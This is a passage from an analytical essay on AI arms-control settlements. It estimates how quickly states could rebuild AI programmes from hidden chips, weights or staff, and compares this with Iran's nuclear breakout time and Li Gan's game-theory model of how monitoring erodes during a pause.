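How quickly a country could retrain its models depends heavily on how many chips it has, and a rival would worry most about chips it didn't know about. The Plan A team estimated how many China could hide from the United States under their proposed agreement. They consider the chips in large data centres, which hold most of the total, easy to find. Only a few companies design such chips and only a few factories make them, so investigators could trace most of the rest through the customer records of firms such as Nvidia and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. According to Astral Codex Ten, the team thinks this would locate 98.5% of existing chips.

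The remaining 1.5% is roughly the most a state could hide, and the team expects the actual amount to be lower. Assuming that a competent Chinese effort began a year before the deal and that American officials also did their jobs well, their median estimate is that China could divert roughly 0.5% of the world's AI compute without leaving unambiguous evidence, with an 80% range of 0.1% to 1.4%. One member of the team thinks an American project could probably divert a similar share, though they have studied that case less closely.

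A fixed share of world compute amounts to more chips every year. Half a percent of the world's 15 million H100-equivalents in early 2026 is 75,000, enough to repeat the smaller training run in about 220 days. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the world's stock tripled during 2025. Plan A's scenario has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, and half a percent of that is a million. The scenario's covert project has only about 500,000, but those could repeat the smaller run in 33 days. An agreement that tolerated the same hidden share in 2029 as in 2026 would therefore allow much faster retraining.

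Concentrated ownership lends the team's 98.5% figure some support. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. Even if investigators found all of that, they would need to trace about 95% of the rest to reach 98.5%. All five companies are also American, so their size helps Beijing count American chips much more than it helps Washington count Chinese ones.

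Evidence on smuggling is less reassuring. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for chips restricted by American export controls. CNAS (2025) calculated that the sellers' claims implied a total stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, but warned that the data were patchy and probably unreliable. If the world's stock then was about 5 million H100-equivalents, a third of the later figure, those chips were about 2% of it. That is slightly more than the entire share that the Plan A team expects to lose track of. The comparison is rough, since several sellers may have advertised the same chips and a treaty would bring far stricter checks than export controls do. Still, smuggled chips are the ones whose final owners are least likely to appear in a manufacturer's customer records.

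Hiding a training run among ordinary phones and laptops looks much harder. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* notes that the largest successful run spread over scattered machines reached only about 0.1% of the scale of a frontier model, and it used specialised AI chips. The Plan A team estimates that training one frontier model on consumer devices would take 5–10% of the world's phones and computers.

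Estimates also differ on how likely a government is to hide chips at all. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog argued that the chance of a covert Chinese project was much higher than the 10% estimated there. The commenter reasoned that if China signed the deal and cheated, it would gain from slowing the United States even if the hidden project failed.

Plan A's figures for hidden compute are only the minimum a state would have after abandoning a shared AI, because a state that broke the agreement openly could also use its declared chips.

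### Whether know-how fades

Chips are useless unless somebody knows how to train a model on them. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi studied the equivalent problem for nuclear weapons in a 1995 article, *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*. Tacit knowledge is skill that people can't fully write down, such as a designer's feel for which changes to a warhead are safe. From the history of how nuclear weapons spread and interviews with their designers, they concluded that such skill was crucial. If design stopped and no new generation learned the craft, nuclear weapons would be uninvented in an important though qualified sense, because a later programme would have to redo some of the inventing.

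Governments can lose the ability to build a particular bomb even if the basic idea survives, which qualifies the premise that Schell and Schelling shared.

Ford found support for this in the American weapons laboratories. In 1989 the United States closed the Rocky Flats plant, which made the plutonium cores of its warheads. Los Alamos delivered its first replacement core in 2003, but the core didn't pass its official quality review until 2007. The new plant cast the metal instead of working it into shape, which changed the core's behaviour slightly, but enough to raise doubts about a finely tuned design. One expert told Ford that relearning after ten years had been very hard, and wondered whether anyone could do it after twenty or fifty.

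The second case is Fogbank, a classified warhead material. When officials planned to refurbish a warhead first deployed in 1978, they discovered that nobody could make Fogbank any more. The government had kept few records of the process, and almost everyone who knew it had retired or left. Technicians worked out a new process, but the result wasn't quite right, and they didn't succeed until 2008. The original process had accidentally added an impurity that improved the material, and the new version was at first too pure to work properly. The original makers didn't know about the impurity, so they couldn't have recorded it.

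Some disarmament advocates welcome such forgetting, since countries that meant to keep the ability to rebuild might lose it without noticing. But forgetting would also widen the differences in rebuilding speed that worry Ford. A dictatorship could order its experts to stay, while a market economy would have to persuade talented people to spend their careers not building weapons.

AI skill probably fades more slowly than skill in building nuclear weapons. The program that trained a model is a much more complete record of the work than a blueprint is of a warhead, because another engineer can run it. Practice is also easier. The United States has not tested a nuclear explosive since 1992, but anybody with a few chips can train a small model. Civilian work would keep many people in practice, and the engineers who maintained the shared AI would be doing work very close to what was forbidden.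 Older models could also help inexperienced people write code and find faults.

Some loss still seems likely. Leading companies keep their best methods secret, and their code relies on particular chips and versions of other software. Small experiments teach engineers little about what goes wrong when they run 100,000 chips. AI could also have its own Fogbank, perhaps an accident in how somebody filtered the training data that made a model better for reasons nobody noticed. A team that rebuilt the data from its written description would then get a worse model and not know why. The best AI assistant available in this crisis would be the shared AI, but that is the system under suspicion, so the rebuilders would have to use public models or whatever they had hidden.

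On this evidence, an inexperienced team with good records might need between six months and two years to learn to run large training jobs. This is a guess, and it is much shorter than the nuclear delays. The parties to a settlement could replace it with a measurement by giving a team of newcomers the records of an old model every few years and timing how long they take to rebuild a small version. If both sides ran the exercise together, neither would mistake it for a real attempt to rebuild.

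### How much new research leaks out

A state whose programme is shut can also gain know-how from research that others are doing. A member of the Plan A team estimated, for three levels of secrecy, how much of the progress made under the agreement a covert project could use.

| Level of secrecy | How it works | Progress a covert project could use | Safety-relevant information that reaches the public |
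|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Companies publish training code and algorithms but guard the weights | 38% | 90% |
| Filtered transparency | A selected group sees everything, cut off from the outside world, and passes on agreed safety findings | 24% | 40% |
| Algorithmic security | The group is cut off in the same way and passes out almost nothing | 7% | 0% |

In the estimates, half of all progress comes from better algorithms and data, and half from the compute that goes into the weights. Under total transparency, 67% of the first half leaks and 10% of the second, so 38% of progress leaks overall. The same calculation gives 24% and 7% for the other two levels of transparency. The published table labels the 67% as the share that secrecy protects, but the totals are correct only if it is the share that leaks.

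The answers depend on the even split, which is a judgement. If algorithms and data accounted for 80% of progress, the leak under total transparency would rise to about 56%, and at 20% it would fall to about 21%. The Plan A team would deliberately get most of its progress from extra compute, because governments can guard chips more easily than ideas.

In a comment on the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the scenario that sets out Plan A, one reader argued that researchers would probably discover and publish a learning algorithm efficient enough to make an AI superhumanly capable on modest hardware. If so, a government could learn very little about how fast its rival could rebuild by counting the rival's chips. Another reader thought such a discovery unlikely, on the grounds that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on having a lot of compute, but agreed that it was an important point of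 disagreement.

The leak would probably be larger under a shared AI than in any row of the table. Plan A's estimates are for a hidden project that picks up what it can from outside, whereas two states that designed and maintained a system together would both know most of how it works. Secrecy could still protect the weights, but each side's staff would take home much of what they learned at the joint laboratory. That would narrow the gap in know-how between the two states and shorten the time each would need to rebuild.

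### Passing the old frontier

An old model would probably be weaker than the shared AI, so a state that wanted a real lead would have to do more than rebuild one. Suppose it uses ten times as much computation as the smaller training run, increasing the total from 5 × 10^26 operations to 5 × 10^27. The same arithmetic gives a first estimate of 331 days on 500,000 chips with the old methods, or 66 days if the state's engineers have learned methods that are five times as efficient.

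The Plan A team's published estimate is far longer. According to Astral Codex Ten, the team calculated that a covert project with 1.5% of the world's chips would need "somewhere north of a decade" to set off an intelligence explosion (a period in which AI systems rapidly improve AI) and gain a decisive advantage. A reader of the scenario found this baffling, because its companies were about a year from superintelligence when they stopped under the deal, and a covert project could read nearly all the new research.

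A member of the team replied that compute is a key driver of progress. The covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, while the world has 200 million and uses about half of them for AI research, 200 times as many as the project has. If progress were strictly proportional to compute, the project would need 200 years to match one year of the world's research. An estimate of a little over a decade therefore only makes sense if the project gets a good deal of help or extra chips bring diminishing returns. The two accounts also describe projects of different sizes, since 500,000 of 200 million chips is 0.25%, not 1.5%. The estimate is best read as a rough guess about a small project with a very ambitious goal.

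Neither condition necessarily holds after a misalignment alarm. A frightened government might want only a model better than its old one and use every chip it could get. Ten million chips would finish the tenfold run in about 17 days, so the delays would then come from data, tests and mistakes. Nobody knows how the frontier clock behaves after that first step, once a rebuilt model can do much of the research on its successor.

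### Ranges for four kinds of hidden capacity

The table below applies the four steps to a state that dismantled its programme five years ago and rebuilds without touching its declared chips. Its lost model took 5 × 10^26 operations to train, and passing the frontier means one tenfold step beyond that. The state has between 75,000 and 500,000 hidden chips. If that is too few, it needs between 4 months and 3.6 years to build a data centre for 500,000, and the table assumes that it can get the chips to fill it. An experienced team needs one to three months to prepare, and its methods are five times as efficient as the old ones when it tries to pass the frontier. An inexperienced team uses the old methods and needs six months to two years to learn, which it can do during construction. The learning time, the preparation time and the fivefold gain are guesses.

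| What the state hid | Running clock (first copy) | Retraining clock | Frontier clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only weights | Days to weeks | Not needed | 1.5 to 4.5 years |
| Only chips | Days to weeks, with public models only | 7 months to 2.5 years | 1.5 to 4.5 years |
| Only people | Days to weeks, with public models only | 5 months to 4 years | 6 months to 4 years |
| All three | Days | Not needed | 3 to 18 months |

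Construction time accounts for the widest ranges in these estimates, so declared chips could change them a great deal. If the settlement left each side an agreed stock of idle chips in working data centres, a state that had hidden only its people could retrain its lost model in about two months instead of five. If the two governments jointly controlled the chip factories, as Plan A proposes, the same state might be unable to get enough chips to fill a new data centre.

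Hidden ingredients are also more useful together than apart. On these assumptions, a state that hid all three would pass the old frontier within 18 months even if everything went slowly, about as soon as a rival that hid only weights or only chips could if everything went well.

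## Comparing rebuilding time with warning time

An estimate of how fast a rival could rebuild is useful only when compared with how long it would take to detect and stop the work. Governments have made this comparison most carefully for Iran's nuclear programme. American officials used breakout time to decide which limits to demand in the 2015 nuclear deal, and later events showed how the margin between rebuilding time and warning time can disappear.

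They used "breakout time" narrowly, to mean the time Iran would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, not the time it would need to have a bomb.

### Calculating breakout time

Natural uranium is about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the chain reaction in a bomb. Weapons normally use uranium enriched to about 90%. Centrifuges enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas so fast that the slightly heavier uranium-238 drifts outwards. To calculate breakout time, an analyst needs to know how much uranium one bomb takes, how much the state has already enriched and to what level, and how much work its centrifuges can do in a year.

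The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, takes 25 kilograms of uranium-235 as the amount at which a bomb becomes possible. At 90% enrichment, that is 27.8 kilograms of uranium. Engineers measure the effort of enrichment in separative work units. If a plant turns F kilograms of feed into P kilograms of product and W kilograms of waste, then

work = P·V(p) + W·V(w) − F·V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x ÷ (1 − x)),

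and p, w and f are the shares of uranium-235 in the product, the waste and the feed. By a common estimate, one of Iran's oldest centrifuges, the IR-1, does about 0.9 units a year, so 5,000 of them do about 4,500.

| Starting material | Uranium-235 left in the waste | Work for one bomb's worth | Time on 5,000 IR-1s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium (0.7%) | 0.3% | 5,360 units | 14 months |
| Reactor-grade uranium (3.67%) | 1% | 1,290 units | 15 weeks |
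| Uranium at 60% | 20% | 62 units | 5 days |

A state with enough 60% enriched uranium for a weapon has already done about 99% of the enrichment work needed to reach weapons grade. The times are approximate because crews would have to rearrange the pipes between centrifuges.

### The deal's one-year floor

In July 2015 Iran agreed to the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. Before the deal, Iran was running about 10,000 IR-1 centrifuges and had several tonnes of low-enriched uranium. On the figures above, those machines could have produced enough enriched uranium for a bomb in seven or eight weeks, and American officials estimated two to three months. The deal aimed to lengthen that time to a year.

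The deal cut the number of centrifuges enriching uranium to about 5,000 and capped Iran's stock at 300 kilograms of uranium gas enriched to 3.67%. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026), these limits would have kept breakout time at a year or more for at least ten years. The arithmetic supports this. The permitted stock contained about 7.4 kilograms of uranium-235, less than a third of what a bomb needs, so Iran would have had to start mostly from natural uranium. Subtracting the work already done on that stock leaves about 4,400 units of enrichment work, just under a year's work for 5,000 IR-1 centrifuges.

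Halving the number of centrifuges alone would only have doubled the time, to about 15 weeks. Most of the extra time came from removing the stock.

The negotiators also tried to shorten the time that governments would need to react. Russia or China could normally veto new UN sanctions. But under the Security Council resolution that endorsed the deal, a party that complained of a serious violation started a 30-day countdown, after which the old sanctions returned unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so one permanent member that was party to the deal could bring the sanctions back. This clause, which diplomats called snapback, was due to expire in October 2025.

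President Trump took the United States out of the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018. From July 2019, the IAEA found Iran exceeding the deal's limits, and in February 2021 Iran ended the extra monitoring. In March 2022 an American official said that Iran might need as little as one week to produce enough material for a bomb. Before the violations began, less than three years earlier, it would have needed a year.

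American officials also concluded that returning to the old limits would not have restored the full year, because Iran's engineers had learned to run better centrifuges.

### Iran after the strikes of 2025

In May 2025 the Defense Intelligence Agency, the US military's intelligence service, estimated that Iran probably needed less than a week to make enough weapons-grade uranium for a first bomb. On 12 June the IAEA's board formally found Iran in breach of its inspection obligations, and Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but Israel started bombing Iran that morning. The United States also bombed sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan on 22 June. The attacks destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating, and the IAEA withdrew its inspectors.

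Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback in late August, weeks before the option to do so expired, and UN sanctions returned at the end of September. Russia and China called the move invalid. In October Iran declared that all its obligations under the deal had ended, according to CSIS, a Washington think tank. In November it cancelled a separate arrangement for bringing inspectors back. Snapback prevented a veto from blocking the sanctions, but it could not force Iran to reopen its plants to inspectors.

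The United States and Israel resumed attacks on Iran on 28 February 2026. A truce began on 7 April but did not settle the nuclear dispute. In September the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years, Hürriyet Daily News reported in *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

Much of Iran's enriched uranium probably survives. Before the strikes, inspectors had counted 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60%, which contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, enough for ten bombs. By November 2026 they had been unable to verify it for more than a year and had also lost track of 8,599.6 kilograms of less enriched uranium, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. Iran's foreign minister said in March that the enriched uranium was under rubble and that Iran had no plan to recover it.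 The IAEA could not rule out that Iran had moved some of it to military use, but it had no proof.

Iran's remaining nuclear expertise is harder to judge. Israel has killed many of Iran's leading nuclear scientists. David Albright, a former inspector quoted in Ynet's *Despite war, Iran could still build nuclear weapon within a year*, said that "knowledge can't be bombed, but know-how certainly can be destroyed". He thought the killings had made it much less certain that an Iranian bomb would work.

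There is also little firm evidence of rebuilding. American and Iranian officials said in 2026 that Iran had not resumed enrichment, but Israeli intelligence concluded that Iran had moved thousands of centrifuges into tunnels at Pickaxe Mountain, near Natanz (Norman, Peled and Ward, *Israel Believes Iran Moved Nuclear Centrifuges into Pickaxe Mountain*, 2026). In six years of satellite images, CSIS analysts found the most road activity there in 2026, but they could neither confirm nor refute the Israeli claim (CP24, *Surge in construction at suspected Iran nuclear site*, 2026).

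Ynet's article also gives American intelligence estimates of the time Iran would need to build an actual bomb. Before June 2025 the estimate was three to six months. Afterwards it was nine months to a year, and the 2026 war did not change it. The first strikes therefore added roughly six months, but they also ended inspections that had been taking place almost daily. Other governments would probably now take longer to notice that Iran was building a bomb, so it is unclear whether they have more warning than before.

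### What the measure leaves out

In the nuclear case, a state must not only enrich uranium but also turn it into metal, shape it, and build an explosive system that compresses it evenly. In 2015 American intelligence thought this extra work would take Iran about a year, though Iran could do it while enriching. In 2023 General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, said "several months". In May 2025, then, Iran was less than a week from having a bomb's worth of uranium and perhaps three to six months from having a bomb.

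Officials concentrated on uranium enrichment because they could monitor it. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, explain that a state can assemble a weapon in small laboratories, while enrichment usually needs large plants that inspectors and satellites can watch. The choice was sensible, but it meant the best-known number described the part of the work that was easiest to measure.

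The one-year figure also covered only the plants Iran had declared. The Congressional Research Service notes that the US government thought Iran more likely to make bomb material in a secret plant. Iraq had set a precedent with a large hidden programme that inspectors largely missed until 1991. Inspectors may also be unable to check a plant they know exists. Seventeen months after Iran declared the Isfahan plant, the IAEA still did not know exactly where it was or whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

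Breakout time also doesn't measure how long governments take to believe a warning and act on it. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (2026), a study of how Iran used its programme between 2023 and 2025, gives a timeline of one case. Around March 2024, American and Israeli intelligence noticed Iranian scientists doing computer modelling, metal work and explosives research that could help build a bomb. By July the American agencies had dropped their usual statement that Iran was not doing the key work on a weapon, but officials still said it had not decided to build one. Israel attacked in June 2025, about fifteen months after the first signs. Doubt explains some of the delay, but the attack had also become less risky by then, because Israel had crippled Hezbollah, Iran's strongest ally, and destroyed Iranian air defences.

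The IAEA's board was slower still. The failures it condemned in June 2025 dated back to 2019.

### The rule for a timely response

A rival can stop a breakout only if

detection time + decision time + response time < breakout time.

The warning time has to be longer than the time needed to decide and respond. Someone checking a settlement should use the shortest plausible breakout time and the longest plausible figures for everything else.

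Suppose a rival would need 30 to 50 weeks to rebuild. Its neighbour would need 4 to 16 weeks to detect the work, 2 to 12 to decide on a response, and 4 to 10 to carry it out. Using the middle of each range, the neighbour finishes in week 24, 16 weeks before the rival. A cautious estimate assumes the rival's fastest rebuild and the neighbour's slowest response, in which case the neighbour finishes in week 38, eight weeks after the rival.

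Allison and Herzog borrow three labels from the political scientist Vipin Narang to describe how a government might pursue breakout. A hedging state builds up its ability under cover of a lawful programme and puts off the decision to make a weapon. A hiding state works in secret, which delays detection. A sprinting state gives up secrecy and works as fast as it can, which shortens breakout. After a misalignment alarm, a government could excuse sprinting by saying that it was protecting itself from the shared AI.

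The rule applies to responses that halt the work, such as cutting off power, sabotage or bombing. If a state can respond only by rebuilding too, it can't satisfy the rule against an equally fast rival, because its response takes as long as the breakout and starts later. If it takes six weeks to detect the breakout and four to decide, the state finishes ten weeks behind, the kind of gap that worried Schelling.

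For AI, the rule gives different answers for different kinds of rebuilding. Retraining a lost model on hidden chips might take seven months or more, which could give a prepared government time to respond. Loading a hidden copy of an old model might take days, and inspectors and cabinets could not realistically act that fast. Since a settlement can't count on stopping a hidden copy from being loaded, it has to make that copy less useful or less frightening.

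Governments can shorten decision time by agreeing on the response in advance, as they did with the snapback clause in the Iran nuclear deal. But they would have to settle beforehand who could invoke it. When the United States tried to use snapback in 2020, two years after leaving the deal, almost the whole Security Council refused to recognise the attempt.

### Did the ability to build a bomb bring power or attack?

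A state may keep its breakout time short on purpose, hoping that rivals will treat it more carefully. If this works, that supports letting both parties to a shared AI keep some ability to rebuild. Political scientists have tested the idea on nuclear latency, and their findings conflict.

Matthew Fuhrmann and Benjamin Tkach built the main dataset for *Almost Nuclear* (2015). It lists some 250 plants for enriching uranium or separating plutonium, built in about thirty countries between 1939 and 2012. They treated a state with a working plant as latent and found that latent states were less likely to become targets in military disputes. By contrast, Rupal Mehta and Rachel Whitlark argue in *The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency* (2017) that latency makes preventive pressure and coercion more likely.

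Neither result is conclusive, because countries do not acquire these plants at random. Japan and the Netherlands have enrichment plants and powerful allies, and few people would expect an attack on them even without the plants. Other states start building plants because they already feel threatened. Researchers can adjust for alliances and past wars, but it is hard to measure how threatened a government felt, and there are few latent states to compare.

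In *Leveraging Latency* (2023), Tristan Volpe uses the cases of Japan, West Germany, North Korea and Iran to argue that a state seeking concessions must believably threaten to build the bomb and believably promise not to if it gets what it wants. A state with little technology can't make the threat believable, and a state very close to a bomb can't make the promise believable, so the best position is around the point at which a state becomes able to produce bomb material.

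Fuhrmann's later book, *Influence without Arms* (2024), finds that latency can deter attacks and increase a state's influence, but can also provoke conflict and arms races. He expects it to deter when the state can produce bomb material, has a lot at stake, and has a programme that is not clearly for weapons. Such a state can threaten to build a bomb, threaten to build one and use it later, or leave an attacker unsure whether it already has one.

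*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), by Sarah Kreps and Fuhrmann, covers attacks on other countries' nuclear facilities from 1941 to 2000, including attacks that governments seriously considered but did not carry out. Governments were more likely both to consider and to carry out an attack when they had fought the other country before, when that country was highly autocratic, and when the two countries' foreign policies diverged.

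Iran has since provided a harder test. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* argues that all of Fuhrmann's conditions for deterrence were arguably present between 2023 and 2025. At first Iran seemed to benefit from its latency. Washington avoided censuring it at the IAEA in November 2023 and March 2024, partly because officials feared that it would expand its programme in response, and partly because the United States wanted to avoid a wider war in the region.

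Israel was much less cautious. In April 2024, after Iran launched more than 300 missiles and drones at Israel, a senior Iranian commander warned that an attack on nuclear sites could make Iran reconsider its policy against nuclear weapons. Israel hit air defences protecting a nuclear site that month, missile factories in October, and the enrichment plants in June 2025. By the autumn of 2024 Iran was making fewer public threats, apparently because its leaders thought the threats invited attack. The weapons-related research continued, so a rival judging only by Iran's speeches would have thought the danger was falling.

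Iran also closed its nuclear facilities to inspectors for a day after the April missile attack, probably because it feared a strike. Other governments could have read the closure as the start of a breakout. In the hypothetical crisis, Southland takes the same risk when it suspends inspections to protect its chips.

Latency gave Iran some bargaining power for about six months, mostly with Washington, and then helped bring about an attack. Arguably, Iran's research had made its intentions too plain to meet Fuhrmann's third condition, but the programme still offered little protection once Israel no longer feared Hezbollah and Iran's missiles.

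Two great powers that kept their nuclear weapons would be harder to attack than Iran, but they would still face Volpe's problem of reassurance. A government with hidden weights could easily persuade its rival that it was able to rebuild, but would struggle to make a credible promise not to.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

Physicists can calculate in advance how much easier enriching uranium gets as the enrichment level rises, and a kilogram of enriched uranium does not help a centrifuge make the next one. An AI model, however, can help its owners build a better one, so each step may shorten the next by an amount nobody can predict. A minimum rebuilding time of one year, calculated from today's methods, might therefore turn out to be four months. For this reason, some advocates of a pause in AI development would aim for a minimum of two or three years.

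The IAEA does not know where Iran's uranium enriched to 60% is, but it does know that the missing stock is enough for about ten bombs. A missing file of model weights has no comparable limit, because its owner can copy it.

Every route to a nuclear weapon requires enriched uranium or plutonium, so a single cap on Iran's uranium stock could add a lot to its breakout time. AI has no equivalent ingredient, because better methods can make up for missing chips and public models can make up for missing weights. The real margin under an AI treaty would therefore be the breakout time of the fastest route to rebuilding.

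## Checking whether the safety margin shrinks over time

Iran's breakout time fell sharply after Iran stopped keeping to the 2015 limits. Under an AI agreement, the margin could shrink even if both sides kept every promise, because chip production would continue worldwide and methods would keep improving. A settlement could therefore satisfy the rule for a timely response when signed and fail it two years later.

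In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan (2026) modelled how fast the safety margin might shrink. Gan's test case is a five-year pause like the one in Plan A. In the model, two countries stop improving their AI but dismantle nothing, so it needs some adjustment to fit a shared AI.

### Why a pause loses time

One country leads and the other is six months behind. The follower can progress through its own research, which goes faster with more compute and better models to help, and by copying the leader. Gan calls this copying diffusion and assumes it closes about 10.6% of the gap each month. At the start, copying supplies 81% of the follower's progress.

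Suppose the leader stops and the follower secretly carries on. The follower needs 12 months to draw level, twice its six-month lag, because there is less left to copy as the gap closes and its own slow research has to cover the last stretch. In a simplified version, where the follower's research runs at a constant speed, the catch-up time is the lag multiplied by

(1 + u) × ln(1 + u) ÷ u,

where u is the follower's progress from copying divided by its progress from research at the moment the leader stops. If copying contributes 3.9 times as much as research, the multiplier is 2.

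During the pause, both countries' models stay the same, but their compute keeps growing. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that research speed rises with its square root, so research capacity doubles every year. A secret project that starts later has the same models but more chips. It would need 12 months to catch up if it started on the first day, 8.61 months if it started after a year, and 5.74 months if it started after two.

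Inspectors who needed ten months to find a secret project would find it in time at the start of the pause but too late a year into it. Comparing only the two countries' best models would miss this change, because the gap between them would stay at six months throughout.

### How much monitoring would deter cheating

Gan then asks whether two governments would pay for enough monitoring to make cheating unattractive. A country's survival is worth 1 and control over the future is worth another 4, which the countries share equally unless one breaks out successfully. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if neither develops more advanced AI, 20% if one does and 40% if both do. Development costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. Each government can therefore expect:

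- 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = **2.5** if both pause;
- 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = **3.2** if it advances and its rival doesn't respond in time;
- 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = **1.0** if both race;
- 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = **0.6** if it waits while its rival advances.

Both governments prefer a mutual pause to a race, but each does best by cheating alone. Without monitoring, both would race.

Inspectors find a secret project at random, at an average rate of m findings a month. If the victim has a response window of w months, the chance that the inspectors miss the project until it is too late is e^(−mw). A cheat whom they catch in time ends up in a race, worth 1.0. Cheating therefore doesn't pay if

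e^(−mw) × 3.2 + (1 − e^(−mw)) × 1.0 ≤ 2.5.

This simplifies to e^(−mw) ≤ 1.5 ÷ 2.2, or mw ≥ 0.383. With a 12-month window, m has to be at least 0.383 ÷ 12 = 0.0319, which is one finding every 31 months on average.

The governments also have to be willing to monitor. Monitoring lowers each one's payoff by 27 × m, and a mutual pause is worth only 1.5 more than a race, so neither will accept an m above 1.5 ÷ 27 = 0.0556. At that rate the window has to be at least 0.383 ÷ 0.0556 = 6.89 months. Gan calls this minimum the critical window.

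| Months into the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Findings per month needed to deter it | Value of pausing after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

The catch-up time reaches 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, enough monitoring to deter cheating would leave both governments worse off than racing, which is worth 1.0. Plan A's pause is more than three times as long as those 18.9 months. The agreement could also collapse before month 18.9, because a government that expects its rival to race still does better by racing too.

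Deterrence is also weak protection, because at the threshold a secret project still has a 68% chance (1.5 ÷ 2.2) of succeeding before anyone catches it. The 32% chance of being caught is just enough to make cheating no better than complying. To cut the cheat's chance of success to 10% at the start of the pause, a government would need ln(10) ÷ 12 = 0.192 findings a month, six times the threshold rate. That would cost each country 5.2 for an agreement worth 1.5, so monitoring would have to become less than a third as expensive to be worthwhile.

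### What moves the date

| Change to the example | Last month at which the agreement holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| The victim needs two months to restart its programme | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| Rival is six months behind but has equal compute | Never holds |

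Cheaper monitoring helps most. The calculation can't go past month 31.8, because from then on Gan's 36-month pause would end before a secret project could catch up. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, argues that near-term research and government policy can cut the cost of verifying AI agreements and ease the related security worries. If so, spending money before a deal could make the deal last longer.

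Matched safety research lets governments tolerate a faster secret project, though it does not slow the project down. If an agreement commits the follower to do as much safety research as the leader, and inspectors also check this, the pause becomes less dangerous. In Gan's simulation of a three-year pause, matched research cut catastrophe risk by 32%. Applying that cut to the example's 10% risk raises the value of pausing from 2.5 to 2.6, makes cheating less tempting, and shortens the critical window from 6.89 to 5.44 months.

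Catch-up times are shortest between similar rivals. At the start, a follower that has as much compute as the leader and doesn't need to copy would catch up in 4.4 months, compared with 12 in the main example, so deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Halving the cost of monitoring would let an agreement begin, because the critical window would fall to about 3.45 months. But on Gan's formula for this case, the catch-up time would drop below 3.45 months after about five months.

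### How far to trust the model

Gan chose illustrative values for the payoffs and the cost of monitoring, and warns that nobody has measured them. The six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time are judgements by the AI Futures Project. The finding that the window shrinks is more robust than the date of the last safe month. The window shrank in every variation Gan tried in which the victim had some time to respond, and doubling the length of the AI takeoff moved the last safe month only from 18.9 to 19.1.

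Some of the model's simplifications matter a great deal for a settlement like the one between Northland and Southland. Its inspectors never raise a false alarm, and everybody believes their findings. Gan also treats being overtaken as a defeat. But in the simulation, a leader that waited out the full 36 months would lose its lead for a time and still reach the most advanced level first. Gan's assumption therefore makes sense only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because whoever holds it could use it to disable something.

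The danger of a race can also weaken deterrence. Gan reran the game with the takeoff model's own risks, in which a race from the start carries an 80% chance of catastrophe. A leader that caught the follower cheating would then rather keep waiting than join the race, so its threat to restart wouldn't be believable. The threat would work only after 6.1 months of safety research had made a race survivable enough, and the agreement would fail anyway by month 10.4. A government that had just received a misalignment alarm might likewise be too frightened of new AI to convincingly threaten to build it.

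### After both sides have dismantled

Two states that have given up their own systems for a shared AI are more alike than Gan's leader and follower. Neither has a frontier model for the other to copy, so each would rely on its own research, public models and what its engineers learned from building the shared AI. That removes the slow last stretch of catching up that protected Gan's leader. In the model, a follower that copies most of its progress has 48% of its original catch-up time left after two years, while one that relies on research alone has 28%.

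The closest case in the paper is a pair of countries with equal capability and equal compute. Any secret advance puts the cheating country ahead at once, so whether the agreement holds depends on how large a lead must be to be decisive. If a decisive lead is 12 months of full-speed progress, the agreement holds until month 12.4. If a six-month lead is enough, the agreement never holds.

Compute is also different because the parties can count declared chips and stop the stock from growing. The window in Gan's model shrinks only because research capacity grows, so sealing a fixed number of chips would stop it from shrinking. But algorithmic progress would continue, and it shortens training runs just as extra chips do.

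The training run in the earlier estimate takes 165 days on 100,000 chips, plus 60 days for an experienced team to prepare. If civilian research doubles training efficiency every year, the rebuilding time on the same chips falls from 225 days at signing to 143 after one year, 101 after two and 65 after five. If the other side needs 24 weeks (168 days) to detect the work, decide and respond, as in the middle case of the timely-response example, its margin starts at 57 days and reaches zero after about seven months.

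The safety margin shrinks more slowly because faster arithmetic doesn't by itself speed up preparation, which could even get slower as know-how fades. None of this applies to loading hidden weights, because that route never had a safety margin.

### The compute-overhang argument

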